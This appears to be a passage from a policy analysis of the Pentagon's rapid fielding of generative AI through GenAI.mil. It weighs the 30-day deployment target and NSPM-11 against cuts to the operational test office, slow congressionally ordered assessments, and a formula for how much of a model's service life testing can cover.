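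Michael's figure of 1.5 million is probably the total number of users. Constantin (2026) repeated it as a count of daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, but Mazol counted only a third as many near-daily users three months later.

The starting point is doubtful too. Mazol dated the 80,000 to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. More than 700,000 people had used the Air Force's NIPRGPT alone by the end of that year, so 80,000 can't be the number who had tried generative AI by December. If Mazol is right, the growth to 1.5 million took about 17 months instead of six.

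*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the weekly figure to a top Pentagon official. This figure is the hardest to explain because it is larger than the total Mazol had given two days before the article appeared. Mazol may have used an old total. The platform may also count users of each model separately, in which case someone who used Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok would count three times.

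Adoption was very fast even by the lowest of these figures. Half a million people were using generative AI almost every day within ten months of the platform's launch, and staff had built 100,000 agents by April. Training grew more slowly. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for it and that there was a waiting list. Those 50,000 are about one in 30 of the 1.5 million.

### The 30-day target

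In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the CDAO, the Department of War's AI office, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Future purchases are to depend heavily on whether a supplier can meet that deadline.

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow fielding, alongside authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The Pentagon's testing manuals are its own policy, so the board could presumably waive them. It is unclear how often the board has used this power.

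Hegseth's stated reasoning was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The CDAO must report how quickly it deploys systems, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use them and on their "mission impact". An error rate could count towards mission impact, but the strategy doesn't call for one.

The strategy also requires modular systems whose parts other companies can replace, which should make a faulty model easier to remove. But it puts at risk the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Those exercises are the easiest place for an army to find out how well its staffs plan without a model, so the rule could leave it without a comparison group.

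The Pentagon has been much slower than its target. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon launched it on 31 August, 203 days later. In June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in "early July", according to Nextgov. Grok took longer, since the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around December. ChatGPT launched with version 5.4 of OpenAI's model, although version 5.6 was already out. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that 5.6 would follow soon.

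The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was a new supplier to the platform. Engineers had to build a separate environment for ChatGPT and get it through security checks, and they shouldn't have to repeat all of that for each new version. The time from version 5.6's public release to its arrival on GenAI.mil would be a better test of the target, but it is unclear how long that took.

Testers could also have used the wait to try the public version of ChatGPT on military paperwork for six months, then repeat the important tests on the military version just before launch. No published results suggest that anyone did this.

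### What the June memorandum requires

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It gives them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff have models at least as capable as those available to the public.

Some commentators have attributed a 30-day limit on fielding new models to NSPM-11. Neither the memorandum's public text nor the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contains such a limit, though the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could contain one. The commentators may have been thinking of the January strategy, or of an executive order that Trump signed a few days before the memorandum. According to Government Executive (2026), that order encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before releasing them.

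Opinions differ on what the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, although he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the parts about responsible use. His co-author Vinh Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards.

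Nguyen's reading fits the text fairly well. The memorandum sets the same 120-day deadline, about 3 October, for faster buying and for standard methods of testing AI. It also asks for a plan that includes an AI test range, if there is money for one. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline for the test methods. They only had to submit the methods to the White House for review before publication, so they might have met it without the public knowing. Until someone publishes the methods or applies them to a model in service, the safeguards will remain much less developed than the fielding.

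### Cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity for independent testing. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects.

Published accounts of the cuts range from about half of the staff to three-quarters, mostly because they compare different dates. The authorised civilian posts in GAO's table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cut was therefore 66 percent at its deepest and 49 percent after the office regained some posts.

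A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), sent on behalf of members of both armed services committees, cites the same audit as showing that civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or 76 percent. GAO's table starts from 89 instead, and it is unclear why. Military staff don't account for the difference, since both figures are for civilians. Authorised posts may be vacant, so none of these numbers measures how many people were at work.

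The office's workload also fell, but by less than its staff did. Its oversight list had 265 weapon programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

| | Programmes on the list | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 265 | 89 | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators, and the January row assumes that the list had not changed. They also understate the loss, since the office no longer oversees 92 of the programmes. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they didn't know well. They said this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped.

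The recovery has been uneven. The cyber assessment programme, whose skills are probably the most relevant to AI, had regained nine of its ten posts by January 2026. The land warfare group had five of its 19 posts left.

GAO's audit covered weapons and gives no evidence that the cuts delayed a test of a chatbot. GenAI.mil is an office platform and may never have been on the list. The cuts matter more for Maven. The Pentagon said in March that it would make Maven a formal programme, partly so that it could be tested rigorously, and the testers would have to find time for it among their other programmes.

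All of the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the senator's letter. The letter asked for them to be restored and set a deadline of 26 August for answers. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied or the office restored the reports.

### The studies Congress ordered

The 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders several studies of military AI. Section 1533 requires an assessment framework that sets more demanding assessments for riskier uses, and it puts the CDAO in charge of the team writing the framework (US Congress, 2025). The CDAO is also responsible for delivering new models within 30 days, so the same office leads the work of deciding how to assess them.

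Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without endangering real systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* notes that the task force is also meant to streamline authorities to operate, the approvals a system needs before it can be used.

In section 1535 the US Congress (2025) ordered a steering committee of very senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists today. Its duties include developing a strategy for adopting such systems that considers the risks, and developing ways for people to override the systems. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the Pentagon must publish an unclassified report on its findings.

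| Date | Fielding | Study |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | NIPRGPT already in use | Test office goes from 89 civilian posts to 30 |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens | Defence act orders the framework and the committee |
| January 2026 | Strategy sets the 30-day target | Test office has 45 civilian posts |
| April 2026 | 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil | Steering committee due |
| May 2026 | Agreements with eight companies for classified networks | GAO briefs Congress on the test office |
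| June 2026 | NSPM-11 calls for new models "without delay" | Assessment team due |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini | Still no assessment team, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| September–October 2026 | About 500,000 near-daily users | NSPM-11's test methods due |
| January 2027 | | Steering committee's report due |
| June 2027 | | Assessment framework due |
| January 2028 | | Assessments of major systems due |

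It is unclear whether the Pentagon has set up the assessment team since August, or whether the steering committee met its 1 April deadline, although the report due on 31 January 2027 should settle the second question. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, section 1512 of the act also required a review, by 31 August, of how the department secures its AI. It is unclear whether Congress received that review.

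Even if the Pentagon meets every remaining deadline, the framework will arrive almost 18 months after GenAI.mil opened, and the assessments up to seven months after that. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the Pentagon's programme managers, sets the act's binding requirements beside the 30-day target. Managers have to satisfy both, but the 30-day target already applies, while the standard for meeting the act's requirements isn't finished.

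Congress has also tried to speed up approvals. Section 1521 of the act requires timelines for officials who authorise cloud software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This could shorten the twelve to eighteen months that Kane and Chaudhry estimate it takes to obtain a single authority to operate.

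### How much of a model's service a test can cover

A simple formula shows how test length and model replacement interact. Suppose a test begins on the day a model enters service and takes T months, and the army replaces the model after R months. The staff then have the results for this share of the model's time in service:

coverage = 1 − T ÷ R

If T is longer than R, the coverage is zero, because the model has gone before the results arrive.

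Developers update frontier models every few months, so four is a reasonable value for R.

| Length of test | Coverage if models last four months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 12 months | None |

If engineers take three months to discover that a new model in the brigade's planning assistant outputs fabricated weight limits for old bridges, the staff will have used it for three months without knowing and will have one month to benefit from the finding before the model is replaced. If the engineers take a year, they will report as the model's third replacement arrives.

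Meeting the 30-day target could lower coverage. When approvals take seven months, the forces will probably skip some versions and keep others for longer, which makes R larger. If every release reaches them within a month, R falls to the interval between releases, and tests have to get shorter to keep coverage the same.

If testers get the model a month before the forces do, the results of a three-month test are available for half of the model's service instead of a quarter. The 30-day review in Trump's executive order could provide that month, but it is voluntary, and Pentagon testers would need to take part in it.

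#### A study from October 2025

Drinkall's study of how models choose targets appeared in October 2025. One of the three models it covered was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 17 months earlier, in May 2024, although some of that time had passed before Drinkall began. An army that adopted GPT-4o at its release and changed models every four months would have replaced it before the results came out, and even one that kept it for a year and a half would have had the results for only the last month.

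As far as the public record shows, GenAI.mil never offered GPT-4o, because ChatGPT joined the platform only in August 2026, with a much later model. Drinkall's results for Gemini 2.5 were more timely, because the platform opened with a Gemini model two months after he published them.

The study still has value despite its zero coverage, because Drinkall's simulation is still usable. Designing a test may take a year, but someone could probably run 30 simulations on a new model and check the output within a week. A one-week test has coverage of about 94 percent.

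The value of R also depends on what the army is studying. The army may replace the model in a planning tool every four months but keep the same screen layout for three years. If a year-long experiment on whether officers notice errors on that screen started when the layout was introduced, its findings would apply for the remaining two-thirds of the layout's life. Slow studies are therefore best suited to things that change slowly, such as displays, training and procedures.

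### The case for speed

Supporters of fast fielding point out that other countries are adopting AI too. Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. If an enemy's staff can plan an attack in an hour and an American staff needs a day, American soldiers may die because of the difference, so a testing rule should account for the harm that delay can cause.

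Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. NSPM-11 argues that AI can enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians, which is plausible for some tools. If software that compares old and new satellite images could have flagged the school in Minab, every month without it exposed civilians to a risk that no test report would have recorded.

Supporters also argue that forces learn most from real use. The January strategy calls for giving operators tools and collecting feedback within days. Users try things that testers don't think of, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses is far more likely to appear among half a million daily users than in a small pilot.

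Finally, many of the old rules were written for software that changed slowly. Michael said that before GenAI.mil, staff didn't know where to go for AI or what they could use it for, "so we just blew through that". He described a report to Congress that would once have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. The coverage formula supports him on one point. A year-long test of a model that lasts four months delays everyone and produces no information about what they are using.

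#### How good is the evidence about China?

NSPM-11 states that America's competitors have been using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text gives no evidence for this, though presidents seldom cite sources in such documents. The claim may rest on secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check it. Too little is public about which generative AI tools Chinese forces have fielded for anyone outside government to say whether China is ahead or how carefully it tests them.

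When Michael compared the United States with China in June, his worry was computing capacity. He said the United States had the best chips, researchers and models, while China had plentiful electricity and no local opposition to data centres. His comparison doesn't suggest that testing holds the United States back. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, is also worried about capacity. He told the conference at which Mazol spoke that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department lacked the capacity for it. If computing power is the bottleneck, skipping tests will save less time than it seems to.

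Even if the claim about China is entirely true, it is an odd reason to test less. A rival that fields unreliable planning tools may make bad plans with them, and the United States would gain little by fielding unreliable tools too.

Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The officer was answering people who want to slow down AI development in general. The argument is much weaker against a proposal for a three-month trial of one planning tool, since the rest of the department could keep using AI in the meantime.

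#### When fielding first is the better choice

The argument that delay does harm is strong, and a worked example shows what it depends on. Suppose a headquarters that plans by hand makes four serious planning errors a week. A new AI assistant has an 80 percent chance of cutting this to two and a 20 percent chance of raising it to eight. A 13-week test would show which.

| Policy | Expected errors avoided in the first year |
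|---|---|
| Field the assistant now and never test it | 42 |
| Test it for 13 weeks, then field it only if it helps | 62 |
| Field it now, test it at the same time, and withdraw it if it does harm | 73 |

The third policy does best because the assistant is probably good and the staff benefit from it during the test. Supporters of speed are right that waiting for the test would lead to about ten extra errors here. The worst policy is to field the tool without testing it, and a shortage of testers makes that more likely.

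But the third policy works only if the army can withdraw the assistant quickly. The Pentagon took about 30 weeks to remove Claude. If the army took that long after the test, the policy would avoid only 49 errors, and testing first would be better. If the army could not withdraw the assistant at all, the policy would avoid only 42, the same as never testing it.

The severity of the harm also matters. If a bad assistant added more than eight errors a week instead of four, testing first would be better even if the assistant could be withdrawn instantly. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for travel forms than for target lists, where a single error can kill a hundred people.

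Similarly, learning through use works only if the users notice when something has gone wrong, and a staff that relies on a summary often can't.

Michael played down the risks of mistakes by comparing GenAI.mil to a web browser, which also has rules about what staff may do with it. The comparison works for misuse, such as looking up forbidden material, but not for errors. A browser shows a page that somebody else wrote, and the reader can judge the author, whereas a chatbot writes the text itself and an officer may pass it on as his own.

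The complaint about obsolete rules is mostly fair, but it is a reason to write better tests and hire people to run them. The Pentagon's main manual on realistic AI testing, as issued, doesn't apply to generative AI, so it is very unlikely to have delayed ChatGPT. That delay came largely from security work, which few supporters of speed would want to skip for a system holding sensitive data.

### Which checks can be made faster

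Benchmark testing is the easiest kind of study to speed up, since software can put a finished set of questions to a new model overnight. The Pentagon appears to want this. ExecutiveGov reports that, through an effort called Mystic Depot, it asked companies for a system that could test newly released models on tasks specific to military missions, with responses due by 24 March. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since bought one. Such a system would need computing power, which Stanley says is in short supply.

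Red-teamers can rerun their old attacks just as quickly, but finding new ones still takes skilled people. Much of the security approval can also be reused when the model has changed but the network around it has not.

Experiments with users are harder to speed up, but much of the time goes into recruiting people and agreeing on the design. An army could keep a standing group of 200 staff officers who spend a morning each month checking plans that contain planted errors. With the materials ready, it could have results for a new model within about two weeks, in time to use them for almost 90 percent of a four-month service life. Mystic Depot's requirements are similar in aim, since the system should also show whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

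How soon rare failures appear depends more on how many times a system is used than on how long it has been in service, so wide fielding makes them quicker to find, provided that enough people are checking. Having enough people is difficult because reading a long report properly takes as long as it always has. A second model could pick out suspicious summaries for them to read first, though it might miss the same errors as the first model.

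Loss of skill takes years to appear, however much staff or computing power a study has. An army can still measure how well its officers plan without chatbots, but this gets harder as more of them use the tools, because an officer who has drafted every plan since December with a chatbot may already have lost some of the skill.
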